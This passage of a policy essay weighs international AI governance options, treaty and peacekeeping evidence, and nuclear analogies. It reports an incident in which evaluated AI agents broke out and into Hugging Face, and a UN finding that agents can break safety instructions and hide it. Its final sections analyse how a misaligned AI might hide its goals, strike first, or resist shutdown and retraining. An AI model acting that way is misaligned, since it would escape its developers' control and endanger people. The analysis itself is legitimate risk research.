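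A joint laboratory would address what makes Tan's race so dangerous, because its members would share the benefits regardless of which one made the breakthrough. But CERN is a misleading precedent in one respect, because its physicists publish results that no member could use to dominate the others. An AI laboratory would have to guard its model weights from its own members, any of which might copy them and leave. Whoever directed the laboratory could also gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is close to Taylor's worry that structures meant to protect humanity could serve a totalitarian regime.

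Governments have already failed once to agree on a similar institution. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and neither trusted the other to do its part later.

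### An emergency forum

An emergency forum would bring governments together when an AI system was already causing harm. States set a nuclear precedent in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, when they adopted a convention that requires a government to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) includes comparable measures for AI, such as tested emergency plans, new communication channels and protection for whistleblowers.

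The September 2026 channel between the United States and China would serve some of these functions, but only for those two countries. Other countries need warnings too. That same month, for example, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

An international alert system can discourage honesty if reporting a danger harms the country that reports it. In public health, the International Health Regulations require governments to report potential international emergencies to the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing them. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, and within days other countries banned flights from southern Africa. A government that expected customers to abandon its AI companies after an alert might wait until it was certain of the danger,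 and by then the AI system could have spread.

### AI institutions in late 2026

The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that governments need solid evidence to regulate AI well but may get it only after the chance to act has passed. In September the panel published a shorter brief on an incident that summer, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*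 (2026) reports that the panel found three conditions for loss of control present together in one real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

The brief came out about two months after the breach, far faster than a climate assessment. But the panel covers only non-military AI, so it could not assess an AI weapon that made a crisis more dangerous. It is also not allowed to prescribe policy, so it could not tell governments to stop a training run.

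The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that the meeting drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, and that the next will be in New York in May 2027. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging: AI's promise for development, unequal access to the technology, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. Loss of control over AI is not on the list. Gaining access to AI is more urgent for many of the governments that attended than restraining it.

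Two other institutions are smaller and more technical:

| | Network of AI safety and security institutes | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, first met in November 2024 | Governments commissioned it after the 2023 Bletchley summit |
| Work | Joint tests of AI models and shared methods | A regular review of the evidence, with contributions from 33 countries to the first full edition in January 2025 |
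| Main gap | China is not a founding member, and the network cannot order a developer to stop | It can inform governments but has no say over what they do |

The network has far less power than the one Scholefield and colleagues propose, which could order a pause. Its members have also changed their emphasis. In 2025 Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Safety Report and the UN panel cover overlapping subjects, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, so governments should not treat agreement between the two as two independent opinions.

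On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the meeting that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). China has started its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which had 29 signatory countries in July (Mills, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, 2026). Two separate sets of institutions therefore look at least as likely as one that includes both countries.

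### Countries that could act as brokers

South Korea, Singapore and India have technical skills and ties to both the United States and China. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls them "technological swing states" and argues that they gain influence because AI is hard to understand. Even developers cannot fully explain why a large model produces a given answer, so governments rely on certificates, audits and disclosure rules instead. A middle power that runs audits both sides trust can influence what counts as safe.

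Singapore might, for instance, test an American and a Chinese model against the same list of dangerous abilities and publish only whether each had passed. Neither country would have to admit its rival's inspectors. Tran describes three strategies that middle powers use: delaying a choice between the two powers, siding with one on selected issues, and helping their rules converge.

The strategies can work against each other. A country that gets American chips and Chinese investment by staying vague has a reason to avoid rules with penalties, because such rules would force it to take sides. Brokers also need both powers to want a deal. In 1986 six countries, including India, Mexico and Sweden, offered to help monitor a halt to nuclear tests. The Soviet Union had already stopped testing and welcomed the offer, but the United States wanted to keep testing.

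### Do treaties achieve their aims?

In 2022 the lawyer Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the first broad statistical synthesis of whether treaties work. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the team went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations. Co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine statistically. The analysis covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist.

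Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The team found no significant benefit from treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems or maritime affairs. Some may have done harm. Countries that joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child had worse human rights practices and more child labour afterwards, possibly because repressive governments signed for the diplomatic rewards and expected no consequences.

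Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed to help. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report no such benefit from procedures for complaints, oversight or transparency. This is awkward for AI, because most of the designs above consist of oversight and transparency. There is also no obvious way to punish the United States or China, which can each veto Security Council sanctions.

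The finding may be less damaging than it looks. The synthesis left out bilateral agreements, such as the Soviet-American missile treaties, which are the closest precedents for a deal between the United States and China. Under those treaties, each side could respond to cheating by building more missiles, and inspections made that threat credible, so the treaties hardly needed penalty clauses. Countries may also add penalties mainly to treaties they already intend to keep, in which case the penalties would explain less of those treaties' success. Finally, the effect of a security treaty is hard to measure when its purpose is to prevent something as rare as a nuclear war.

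Poirier and Hoffman also found signs that treaties work better when fewer countries negotiate them, perhaps because large conferences weaken the text until everyone can accept it. But *Global, selective, or both?* argues that only a global agreement helps with arms races, because a single country building AI weapons outside an agreement gives its members a reason to build them too.

Either a small or a broad membership can be right, depending on how many countries can build the dangerous technology. Very few can train the most capable models today, so a small group could cover most of the danger from those models. It would not be enough for cheap drones or freely downloadable models.

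### A treaty to end war

The broadest proposal is a treaty that would outlaw war in general. *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (Draper, 2020) proposes it in response to the danger of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, appearing in a world that still treats war as normal. Draper has developed the proposal with Elias Carayannis and others. Members would promise not to wage war on each other, including with cyber or AI weapons, and would take complaints to the UN. They would also track deaths from armed conflict and teach peace in schools. An optional protocol covers civil wars, and a separate convention would ban superintelligent weapons. The treaty would take effect once 40 countries had ratified it.

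The pact's best feature is that governments could sign it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or letting anyone count their AI chips. Most countries are not at war with a neighbour, so they would give up little by joining. If the great powers joined and believed each other's commitments, each would have less reason to fear a preventive attack and less reason to rush AI development.

Draper and Carayannis expect reluctant governments to join out of concern for their reputations. They rely on archival research by the political scientist Giovanni Mantilla, who found that American and British officials accepted the 1949 Geneva Conventions, despite doubts about some of the rules, partly because they cared how other countries saw them. Hoffman's team offers some support for this, having found larger effects when researchers evaluated treaties at signing than at later legal stages. That suggests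 social pressure matters more than legal force.

But the UN Charter already forbids states to attack each other, and earlier promises to renounce war did not prevent it. Japan and Germany both signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, and Japan invaded Manchuria three years later. The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue that the pact still helped to make conquest illegitimate in the long run, but such a slow effect would be of little help if the dangerous period for AI lasts only a few years. Draper also concedes that the proposed treaty could not cope with non-state actors, which might include a private AI company.

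Draper and Carayannis also hope that a superintelligence would respect the treaty. Some researchers have suggested building AI to do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Such a system might take the treaty as evidence that humanity wants peace, even if a politician ordered it to attack. Draper and Carayannis add that a superintelligence might want to avoid the stigma and united resistance that would follow a breach. They suggest inviting a young superintelligence to sign the treaty.

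This argument is weakest for the systems that people have most reason to fear. An AI that cared what humanity wanted would hardly need a treaty to learn that people prefer peace, because it could learn that from existing writing. A misaligned AI could understand the treaty perfectly and still give it no weight. Fear of resistance would restrain such an AI only until it was strong enough to win. This is Fearon's commitment problem, with the AI as the rising power.

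The UN panel's September brief also counts against the idea. It warns that current training methods can lead agents to knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Agents that disregard their developers' direct instructions seem unlikely to defer to a promise between governments. The agents in the brief were not superintelligent and were not deciding whether to start a war, so the evidence is only suggestive. A treaty could still influence AI if developers trained their systems to refuse to plan attacks that it forbids, but the result would depend on how well the training worked.

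### Can institutions be built in time?

António Guterres convened an advisory body on AI in October 2023. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) traces the steps from there to a global compact in 2024 and the resolution of August 2025. The resulting UN panel, which can only give advice, released its preliminary report 32 months after the advisory body began. *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports the panel's finding that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months. At those rates, it would have grown between 24-fold and 256-fold over those 32 months.

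States can move faster after a shock, as they did after Chernobyl. It helped that the IAEA already existed and that its experts had drafted guidelines on reporting accidents the year before. The UN panel could likewise respond to the Hugging Face breach within two months because its members were already in place. This is a good reason to create institutions before anyone agrees on what powers they should have, although governments may then treat a weak institution as a substitute for action.

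At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked governments to agree by next year on a framework for managing AI risks. He called for independent, credible oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) adds that it should include all countries. A year could be enough to create a duty to report serious incidents and a small office to receive the reports, but it is very unlikely to be enough to set up inspectors with a right to enter American and Chinese data centres.

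## What the record of conflict prevention shows, and whether it carries over to AI

Governments have never had to enforce a treaty on advanced AI, but they have often tried to stop wars. The UN has set up more than 70 peacekeeping missions since 1948, and outsiders have mediated in about a third of international crises since the First World War. Researchers have used these cases to estimate how much outside help reduces violence. Most results are encouraging, but nearly all come from countries much weaker than the United States and China.

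### What peacekeepers achieve

The evidence is strongest for peacekeeping. *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (Walter, Howard and Fortna, 2020) reviews the statistical research and concludes that scholars should move on from asking whether peacekeeping works to studying how, when and why it does. In the World Bank's *Most people think peacekeeping doesn’t work. They’re wrong*, Walter writes that peacekeepers help to contain civil wars, make settlements more likely to succeed and lengthen the peace that follows. She attributes the failures mainly to missions arriving late, as in Rwanda, having too few soldiers or lacking a mandate to use force.

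In UN Geneva's *Does UN peacekeeping work?* (2022), Howard says that two thirds of the missions completed since the Cold War succeeded, meaning that they carried out their mandates and left. This figure leaves out unfinished missions, such as the UN force sent to Cyprus in 1964, where there was still no settlement when Howard spoke. It also provides no comparison with what would have happened without peacekeepers.

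In *Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations*, Hegre, Hultman and Mokleiv Nygård (2019) estimated how peacekeeping affects the chance that a civil conflict starts, escalates, continues or returns, then used those estimates to simulate conflict worldwide from 2001 to 2013 under different UN policies. Earlier studies had mostly examined one effect at a time, which misses how the effects build on each other. A mission that reduces the fighting this year makes the war easier to end in a few years, and a country at peace is less likely to spread war to its neighbours.

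*U.N. Peacekeeping Really Can Be Effective* (Hegre, Hultman and Nygård, 2018) estimates that if the UN had stopped all peacekeeping in 2001, three or four more countries would have been in major conflict by 2013. If it had instead sent well-funded missions with strong mandates to most conflicts, there would have been two or three major conflicts in 2013 rather than six. This policy would have cost about $200 billion over the 13 years and saved about 150,000 lives compared with no peacekeeping. That is roughly $1.3 million per battle death prevented, not counting deaths from hunger or disease caused by war.

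The simulation is less reliable for the ambitious policy. The six major conflicts of 2013 were in Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Iraq, Nigeria, Pakistan and Syria. The Security Council could not agree on a mission to Syria, and Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, would have been very unlikely to admit foreign soldiers with orders to fight. The simulation therefore takes lessons from wars that peacekeepers could enter and applies them to some that they probably could not have entered.

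### How the choice of cases can mislead

A selection effect arises when the cases that receive help were already different from those that don't. Suppose there are 200 ceasefires. Without peacekeepers, half are fragile, with a 60% chance that war will resume, and half are solid, with a 20% chance. Peacekeepers halve the risk in both groups, and the UN sends them to 80 of the fragile ceasefires and 20 of the solid ones.

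| | Wars that resume with peacekeepers | Wars that resume without peacekeepers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fragile ceasefires | 24 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| Solid ceasefires | 2 of 20 | 16 of 80 |
| All ceasefires | 26 of 100 | 28 of 100 |

Peacekeepers prevented 26 wars, because 52 of the 100 ceasefires they monitored would have collapsed without them and only 26 did. Comparing only the totals would make it look as if they had made almost no difference.

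The bias can also make peacekeepers look more effective than they are. If the UN sent peacekeepers to 80 solid ceasefires and 20 fragile ones, and they achieved nothing, war would resume in 28% of the cases with peacekeepers and 52% of the cases without them. The missions would appear to cut the risk almost in half.

Fortna dealt with this problem by examining where peacekeepers go after civil wars and then adjusting for how hard peace was to keep in each place. Peacekeepers tend to go to the harder cases, so comparisons without this adjustment probably understate their effect. Other researchers match each war that received peacekeepers with a similar war that did not. But Di Salvatore and Ruggeri (2017), in *Effectiveness of Peacekeeping Operations*, point out that matching accounts only for differences researchers can observe. For example, a government might invite peacekeepers because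 it privately expects the fighting to die down, and no dataset would record that expectation.

Allison Carnegie and Christopher Mikulaschek measured the effect of peacekeepers who were sent for reasons unrelated to how a war was going, as The World's *Peacekeeping work* (2020) describes. The presidency of the Security Council passes from one member to the next each month in alphabetical order, and when a country holds it, the Council sends more peacekeepers to wars in that country's region. Each hundred extra peacekeepers sent for this reason prevented about 17 civilian casualties a month. A similar test using countries' temporary seats on the Council gave a figure of 12, but members win those seats in elections, so that test is less random.

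The presidency test has a weakness too, because a country that uses its month in charge to get more peacekeepers for a neighbour might also send aid or pressure the rebels. The estimated effect of peacekeeping would then include the effects of those actions. Still, the test provides some of the best evidence that peacekeeping itself saves lives.

The extra peacekeepers reduced killings by rebels but had almost no effect on killings by governments. Peacekeepers usually need the government's permission to stay, so they have good reason to avoid confronting it.

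### Soldiers and observers

Peacekeepers can deter attacks, hold leaders to their agreements, and tell each side what the other is doing. Unarmed observers mainly provide this information. Di Salvatore and Ruggeri report that deploying more UN troops reduces fighting on the battlefield, but deploying more police or observers does not. This is discouraging for AI because most proposed agreements would rely on inspectors who could report violations but not stop them.

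Other results make military strength look less important. Fortna found no clear difference in how well peace held under missions authorised to use force and under missions that depended on consent. She argues that this is because peacekeepers work largely through political and economic pressure. Force may matter most against local commanders whom national leaders do not fully control.

Peacekeeping can also delay a settlement. Di Salvatore and Ruggeri describe a 2005 study by Michael Greig and Paul Diehl, who found that negotiations were less likely to take place where peacekeepers were present, and less likely to succeed when they did. Once the fighting stops, both sides have less reason to make painful concessions. A pause in AI development could have the same effect if it removed the sense of urgency before governments had agreed on what should follow the pause.

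All of these studies concern wars that had already begun. The UN has only once deployed a force purely to prevent a war, in Macedonia in the 1990s, and Walter credits that mission with success. It ended in 1999 when China vetoed its renewal, shortly after Macedonia had recognised Taiwan. Fighting broke out two years later. One case cannot prove that the peacekeepers had been preventing a war, but it shows how easily a great power can end a mission over an unrelated dispute.

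### Why mediated agreements can break down

Beardsley defines mediation as outside involvement that all sides permit. It ranges from providing a room for talks to threatening or paying the parties until they agree. In theory, even a mediator with no money, army or inside information can help. Each side tells the mediator in confidence how strong it is, and the mediator proposes terms without repeating everything it hears. A weak side can then be more honest, because its rival is less likely to learn of its weakness and exploit it.

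In *Agreement without peace?*, Beardsley (2008) examined international crises from 1918 to 2001 and found that, in the short run, mediation helps the parties find terms they can both accept. But the resulting agreement can be less durable than one they would have reached by themselves.

Suppose a government expects to gain 50 a year by continuing a war, so it refuses peace terms worth 40 a year. A mediator then adds aid worth 15 a year, which brings the total to 55, and the government signs. If the aid stops five years later, peace is again worth less than war. The agreement may also fail if the aid continues but the government grows stronger and could gain 60 a year by fighting.

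The historical cases in Beardsley's *The mediation dilemma* include the diplomacy of Henry Kissinger and Jimmy Carter. Carter's mediation between Egypt and Israel led to a lasting peace treaty in 1979, but the United States has kept giving both countries large amounts of aid, and American influence never faded in the way Beardsley warns about.

A selection effect could explain part of Beardsley's result. Countries that can settle a dispute easily rarely need a mediator, so mediated agreements may fail more often because the disputes were harder to settle. Even so, temporary incentives would likely be a problem for an AI agreement too. Gulf investors or European governments might persuade Washington and Beijing to accept limits by offering money or market access, but those rewards could look small once one side expected AI to make it far richer.

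### Membership in international organisations

Countries that belong to many of the same international organisations might fight less because the organisations help prevent conflict, or they might join the same organisations because they already get along. In *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Promote Peace?* (2004), Charles Boehmer, Erik Gartzke and Timothy Nordstrom tried to separate organisations that could plausibly prevent conflict from those that could not. They reasoned that to prevent conflict, an organisation has to give governments credible information about each other or change what they stand to lose by fighting, which an association of postal services does not do.

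Shared membership was not enough by itself. Organisations were more likely to reduce disputes if they dealt with security, had well-developed institutions (such as procedures for mediation or enforcement), and had members with similar interests. The selection effect could explain the last condition, because countries with similar interests have less to fight about.

By these criteria, the UN's new AI bodies would do little to prevent conflict between the United States and China. They have no enforcement powers, the scientific panel cannot examine military AI, and the two countries' interests differ on many of the important issues. A small organisation with authority over security might do more, but it would be much harder to create.

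### Early warning

Outsiders who want to prevent a war have to know where to act. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone et al., 2010) used data from 1955 to 2003 to predict civil wars and collapses of government two years ahead. Its model used only a few variables and distinguished countries that became unstable from those that did not with more than 80% accuracy.

That is less useful than it sounds, because such crises are rare. Suppose 3 of 160 countries are heading for one, and a model classifies 80% of both the troubled and the stable countries correctly. On average, it will identify 2.4 of the 3 but also raise false alarms for about 31 of the other 157, so only about one warning in 14 will be right. A foreign ministry could make a few phone calls to all of the roughly 34 flagged countries, but it could not send a peacekeeping mission to each.

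Forecasters also predict conflict better in countries with recent violence than in peaceful ones, because past violence is one of the best predictors. Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call new outbreaks in previously peaceful countries the "hard problem" of conflict forecasting, though they found that computer analysis of newspaper articles helps. A great-power war after decades without one would be an example of this hard problem.

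Accurate warnings do not always lead to effective action. In January 1994 the commander of the UN force in Rwanda, Roméo Dallaire, told headquarters that an informant had described hidden weapons and plans to kill Tutsi. Headquarters refused permission to seize the weapons, and the genocide began three months later. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, American and British officials warned publicly that it was coming, but neither the warnings nor the diplomacy that followed prevented it.

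### What scholars take from nuclear history

Peacekeeping is a poor guide to how great powers control a technology they want for themselves, so most writers turn to nuclear weapons instead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover early attempts to control the bomb, strategy between rivals, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

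Scholars generally accept that both technologies can bring great benefits, can do harm on a global scale, and matter for national power. Many also find the vocabulary of deterrence and stability useful. The comparison seems least controversial for domestic safety rules, where writers borrow practices such as incident reporting and requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe enough.

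Much of the rest of the record concerns what to avoid. In 1946 the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as a way to lock in American nuclear dominance, so an AI plan that preserves one country's lead is unlikely to attract its rival. The philosopher Toby Ord draws another warning from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. Secrets leaked even from that project, so an AI company should not count on keeping a lead long enough to do safety work at the last moment.

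Scholars mostly reject the idea that competition over AI as a whole is an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology used throughout the economy, but they see a possible arms race in its military uses. Many also reject copying the International Atomic Energy Agency directly for AI, because the agency has had trouble with enforcement and software is difficult to monitor. Governments also still disagree about the risks from AI, whereas the danger of nuclear weapons was widely accepted after Hiroshima.

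Hatz argues that the analogy still has value despite these differences, because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. This is fair, but it makes the analogy very hard to discredit, since it counts as useful whether or not the policy transfers. Hatz also included only works that engage with nuclear history and make recommendations for AI, so the review is less likely to include people who think the comparison is a waste of time. The 43 works are therefore better evidence of how researchers have used the analogy than of how many experts accept it.

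The Non-Proliferation Treaty may also be a limited precedent for AI. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons and wanted to stop other countries from getting their own. The United States and China have not reached a similar understanding about AI. If either still hopes to win outright, it has less reason to accept shared restrictions.

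### From civil wars to great powers

The most obvious objection to applying this evidence to AI is that peacekeepers work where outsiders have more power than the people fighting. No outside force could deter the United States or China, and either can veto any UN mission. Even much weaker governments can send peacekeepers away. Egypt ordered the UN force out of Sinai in May 1967, and war with Israel began less than three weeks later. UN observers have watched the ceasefire line between India and Pakistan since 1949, but the two countries have fought several wars in that time, including one in 1999, when both had nuclear weapons.

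One reply is that ending smaller wars would itself make a great-power war less likely. Kempkey and colleagues point to India and Pakistan, which are backed by rival great powers for the first time, and to Sudan, where six outside states are involved and Russian and American naval forces operate close to each other. In their model of escalation, halving the number of smaller wars would halve the number of great-power wars that grow out of them, if nothing else changed. But the Security Council is most likely to deadlock over wars in which its permanent members back opposite sides, so peacekeepers would mostly end the wars least likely to spread. The real reduction in great-power wars would therefore probably be smaller.

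A second, stronger reply is that two great powers could respond to violations of an AI agreement without outside help. In a civil war, one side may have to disarm and depend on outsiders for protection, which is why the number of troops matters. Great powers that limit AI keep their armies and can restart their research, so inspectors would only need to inform them of a violation in time for them to respond. The poor record of observers in civil wars therefore does not mean that inspectors would fail in an AI agreement. That record becomes relevant if one country gains such a lead that its rival can no longer respond.

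The peacekeeping figures therefore do not apply directly to the United States and China, but the objection does not refute the more general finding that outsiders can help rivals by giving them reliable information.

### Private companies

Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but private companies now lead in AI. Fujimoto and Benz note that companies racing each other may give too little weight to national interests. A president who promised restraint would have to make several firms comply, and some might prefer to move abroad or release their models before new rules took effect.

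Peacekeepers face a similar problem when national leaders sign a ceasefire but a local commander who profits from the war keeps fighting. Di Salvatore and Ruggeri describe research suggesting that political pressure on leaders is not enough in such cases and that peacekeepers are also needed locally. For AI, this is an argument for placing inspectors in companies and data centres as well as holding talks between governments.

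The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is also a good precedent for inspecting private firms under a treaty. It requires governments to declare commercial plants that handle certain chemicals and to let international inspectors visit them. Chemical companies helped work out the rules, partly because they did not want to be associated with weapons. But they gave up very little revenue, while a limit on AI could block a company's most valuable product.

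The reply works for the largest developers, which need huge data centres and are easy for a government to find, but not for models that anyone can download, because no company or government can recall every copy. Commercial pressure would remain if relations between the two countries improved, so the main gap is the remaining motive to race rather than a lack of legal power to regulate.

### Speed

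Arms control negotiations usually move more slowly than the technology they are meant to limit. The first Soviet-American talks on limiting nuclear missiles began in November 1969 and took two and a half years. During that time the United States began to deploy missiles carrying several warheads that could each hit a different target. The 1972 agreement limited missile launchers but not warheads, so both sides could keep adding warheads without violating it. Fujimoto and Benz warn that AI could also advance during negotiations, and faster than nuclear weapons did.

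A crisis can speed up politics and give diplomats a brief opening, but they may not have an agreement ready to sign. Hatz describes work by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe on the years from 1944 to 1951, when leaders took seriously proposals for international control of nuclear weapons that would normally have seemed naive. None of those proposals succeeded, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not take effect until 1970.

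Negotiators can do better by basing agreements on things that change slowly. A list of dangerous model abilities may be out of date within months, but a rule about who calls whom after an accident can last for years. Chip factories also take years to build, so a register of where the chips go is less likely to become obsolete than a ban on a particular training method. Governments could prepare these measures before a crisis, and simple ones need not take long. The hotline between Washington and Moscow was working ten months after the Cuban missile crisis.

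This resolves the objection for hotlines, emergency plans and chip registers, but for a full treaty it does so only if AI development slows down or governments agree to pause it while they negotiate.

### Counting software

A trained model is a file, so it is harder to verify than a missile, which is large and stays where an army puts it. Most scholars in Hatz's review who discuss verification treat this as a serious problem. In the best-known reply, Mauricio Baker argues that verification could be about as manageable for AI as for nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrate on chips and develop the methods early. Concentrating on chips could help because few companies can make the ones that leading models need.

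Chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they give off no radiation. Girish Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on computing power, concede that nothing in nuclear history resembles the release of a trained model. Unlike a country that steals a bomb, a group that steals a model's weights can make as many copies as it can store, and it needs far fewer chips to run them than the developer needed for training.

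Counting chips therefore works well as long as the danger comes from training new models in large data centres, but it does little about a dangerous model that already exists outside them.

### When there may be no second try

Peacekeeping improved because the UN could learn from its failures. After Rwanda and Bosnia in the 1990s, it changed its mandates and sent larger forces. If an AI system caused human extinction, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. A success rate of two thirds, which is very good for civil wars, would therefore be far too low for preventing extinction.

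Imperfect protection is still worth having. If humanity faced ten dangerous episodes, each with a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, it would have about a 60% chance of surviving all ten. If better crisis management halved the risk in each episode, that chance would rise to about 78%. But the failure rate of crisis management is unknown, so it should not be the only safeguard, and governments should be cautious about removing others just because it seems to be working.

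People can also learn from smaller accidents. There has never been a full nuclear war, yet governments changed their procedures after false alarms and the Cuban missile crisis. AI developers have already had incidents to study, such as the breach of Hugging Face in 2026. Alejandro Ortega, one of the writers in Hatz's review, recommends deciding in advance which events companies must report, so that they cannot redefine an embarrassing event afterwards.

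This reply works only for catastrophes that resemble the accidents before them. Engineers can learn about weak network security from an agent that breaks out of a test by mistake, but they may learn much less about a more capable system that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped. Researchers would also have no past losses of control over advanced AI against which to check their warnings, whereas Goldstone and colleagues could compare their forecasts with decades of real crises.

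### Which findings carry over

Findings about why agreements hold or fail are more likely to apply to AI than estimates of how much violence a particular mission prevents.

| Finding from conflict research | Does it carry over to AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements weaken when outside rewards or pressure end | Yes | The same incentives would apply to governments that limit AI |
| Help that arrives late achieves less | Yes | Channels and inspectors are hard to set up during an emergency |
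| Most warnings of rare disasters are false alarms | Yes | This follows from how rare the disasters are |
| Reliable information helps rivals keep an agreement | In part | They must still be able to respond to a violation |
| Organisations prevent conflict better when they have real powers over security | In part | The United States and China would have to grant those powers |
| Ending smaller wars reduces the danger of larger ones | In part | Peacekeepers may be unable to enter the most dangerous wars |
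| Larger forces of peacekeeping troops reduce violence | No, for the great powers themselves | No outside force could restrain them |
| Forecasting models can identify the countries most at risk | No, for loss of control | There are no past catastrophes from which to build a model |

The two-thirds reduction in major conflict that Hegre and colleagues simulated and the 17 civilian casualties a month in Carnegie and Mikulaschek's study are no evidence of how far diplomacy could reduce existential risk from AI. Both figures are about soldiers protecting people from armed groups that the soldiers could fight.

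## Conflict between people and AI systems

The wars and treaties described so far had people on both sides. If developers lost control of a misaligned AI system, people might come into conflict with the system itself. States with conflicting aims usually settle their disputes without fighting because war is so destructive. A few scholars have recently asked whether people and AI systems could do the same.

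### Which AI systems the theory covers

The philosopher Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) applies the bargaining model of war to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can anticipate what people will do, and have roughly human-level power. People could switch off a much weaker system, and a much stronger one would have little reason to bargain with them.

AI systems would have to act together to fight a war, but they would not need a government. Goldstein thinks the conflict could resemble a civil war, in which loosely coordinated AI systems disrupt a state from within. They might also organise gradually, for instance by pooling money in digital currencies and voting online.

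### Why the two sides might fail to reach a deal

States sometimes fight because they disagree about who would win, and Goldstein expects such disagreement to be unusually common between people and AI. No one can tell from a benchmark score who would win a war, and there has been no past war between people and AI to learn from. The fighting might take place mostly on computer networks, and researchers cannot reliably read an AI's plans from its internal workings. People and AI may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Leaders who think of AI as an obedient tool might put their own chance of winning at 100% and never consider a deal.

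Commitment problems could be worse still. AI systems become more capable as developers use more computing power, and progress could speed up sharply if AI improved itself. People would then be in the position of Fearon's declining state, unable to rely on a promise from a rival that will soon be much stronger. Some of the most likely terms of a bargain would also shift power. An AI that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later dispute, as would people who let an AI improve itself.

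An early attack by people would not necessarily increase existential risk, because they might be switching off a misaligned system before it could hurt anyone. The danger is that the AI foresees the attack and strikes first, or hides its goals until it is too strong to stop.

Goldstein also worries that people and AI could not keep a war limited. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies can hold back without an explicit agreement if there is an obvious line to stop at, such as a coastline or the first use of nuclear weapons. But AI may have no civilians or cities that people could spare in return for it sparing theirs, and its data centres may be inside human cities. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and its enemy gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore worthwhile only for a side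 that thinks its enemy is more than 50% likely to do the same.

Goldstein's proposals include better tests of AI capabilities, a cap on how fast those capabilities grow, and a physical territory for AI, perhaps in Antarctica, so that there would be a border to respect. The cap seems the most promising because it would slow the shift in power and give researchers more time to measure it. A separate territory might make a war easier to limit, but it would also give a misaligned AI a base that people could not easily shut down.

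Another suggestion is to include AI in democratic institutions, since democracies almost never go to war with each other. That evidence comes from states whose voters could die in a war or lose their children in one, and an AI with backup copies might not vote the same way.

### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

The legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems some of the rights that companies already have. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from current law, under which an AI system is its developer's property. A developer that finds its system pursuing the wrong goals has good reason to delete or retrain it, and the system therefore has good reason to resist. They illustrate the result with these payoffs:

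| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People do not attack | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this model, an attack by people includes shutting down or retraining the AI. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects people to delete it.

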